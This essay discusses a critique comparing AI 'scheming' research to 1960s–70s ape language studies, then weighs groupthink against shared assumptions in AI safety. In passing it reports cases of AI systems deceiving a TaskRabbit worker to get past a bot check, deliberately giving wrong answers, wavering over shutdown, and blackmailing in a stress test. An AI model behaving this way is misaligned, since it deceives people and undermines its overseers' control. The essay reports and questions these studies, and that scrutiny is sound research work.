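People in a field who have the same worries may be too quick to accept evidence that confirms those worries. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that this could be happening in research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

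A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers, who had raised her almost as a child, took this as evidence of real language. Researchers on other apes made similar claims until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim often repeated signs for food until he was fed. Funding for ape language research then collapsed.

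Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes human intentions to models. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models told to give wrong answers to dangerous questions did so, which might only show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving models conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, to see whether they waver in the same way as when told both to finish a task and to shut down. If they do, wavering over shutdown is weak evidence that models want to survive.

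They add that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of these papers, and that this group belongs to a close community which expects very powerful AI soon, creating a risk of "groupthink". They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they acknowledge that some studies already use good controls. Their criticisms apply only to experiments published by mid-2025, and later evidence could still support the hypothesis that AI systems scheme.

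A researcher who had worked on four of the papers welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it, including the need for controls when estimating how often models misbehave. But he argued that a single example can show that a failure is possible, and that someone trying to break a safety measure needs only one case where it fails. He rejected the complaint about language, arguing that it is reasonable to describe a model playing a character in terms of that character's beliefs and aims. He also objected that his team had clearly presented its blackmail experiment as a stress test from the beginning, while the critics wrote as if they had found this in an appendix.

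Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some readers thought the paper summed up problems they had complained about for years, while others privately thought it missed the point. He is more concerned that tests of AI systems influence which dangers get money and researchers, so a test that exaggerates scheming takes resources away from other threats. He expects that frightening demonstrations bring enough new money into the field to make up for this, but thinks they could damage the field's credibility, leave the extra money tied to one topic, and make progress difficult to measure.

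The comparison is decent evidence of weak methods and much weaker evidence of groupthink. Summerfield and colleagues found no formal peer review for any of the main studies they discussed, and researchers rushing to study a new subject could make the same mistakes even if they disagreed with one another. A better test of groupthink would be whether people who doubt that AI is dangerous get different results when they run the same experiments.

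Terrace's role also complicates the lesson about variety. He had hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees, and he changed his mind because he kept complete records and analysed them. Summerfield and colleagues likewise work for an institute that takes the dangers of AI seriously. Both criticisms came from people who cared about the question and used stricter methods, and the AI criticism also drew on the history of another discipline. A field might get much of this benefit by hiring a few experimental psychologists with the authority to criticise its studies, without otherwise changing its membership.

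### The case for shared assumptions

There is also a reasonable argument that groups with a lot in common are good for a field. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated communities whose members differed in ability and knowledge. Mixing people of different abilities within each neighbourhood of the network worked best at all time scales. Grouping people with similar knowledge worked best in the long run, because it kept the neighbourhoods different from one another, whereas if everyone mixes with everyone, they all soon know the same things.

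This supports the readers of the statement on pluralism who defended small, like-minded communities. The group that studies food after a catastrophe can agree about its problem without making the wider field uniform, as long as other teams see things differently. The defence is weaker for AI safety, where so many organisations share donors and buildings. One large community spread across many organisations would lack the advantages of separate communities that Gomez and Lazer describe.

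Shared assumptions also save time, which matters more when a catastrophe could come soon. Suppose a close-knit community takes four years to settle on a strategy and has an 80% chance of choosing the right one, while a more varied community takes ten years and has a 90% chance. If the catastrophe is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years, the close-knit community has a 64% chance of finding the right strategy in time (0.8 × 0.8), against 45% for the varied one (0.5 × 0.9). If the period is 100 years, the varied community does better, with 81% against 77%. On these numbers, a long debate makes sense for asteroid researchers but not for AI researchers who expect a crisis within a decade.

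However, those AI researchers belong to a community that people tend to join because they expect a crisis. A varied group should be better at estimating how much time is left, and the researchers need that estimate to decide whether there is time to make the field more varied. If they still misjudge their colleagues' forecasts, as they did in AE Studio's survey, some of them may be hurrying because they wrongly think their colleagues agree that little time is left.
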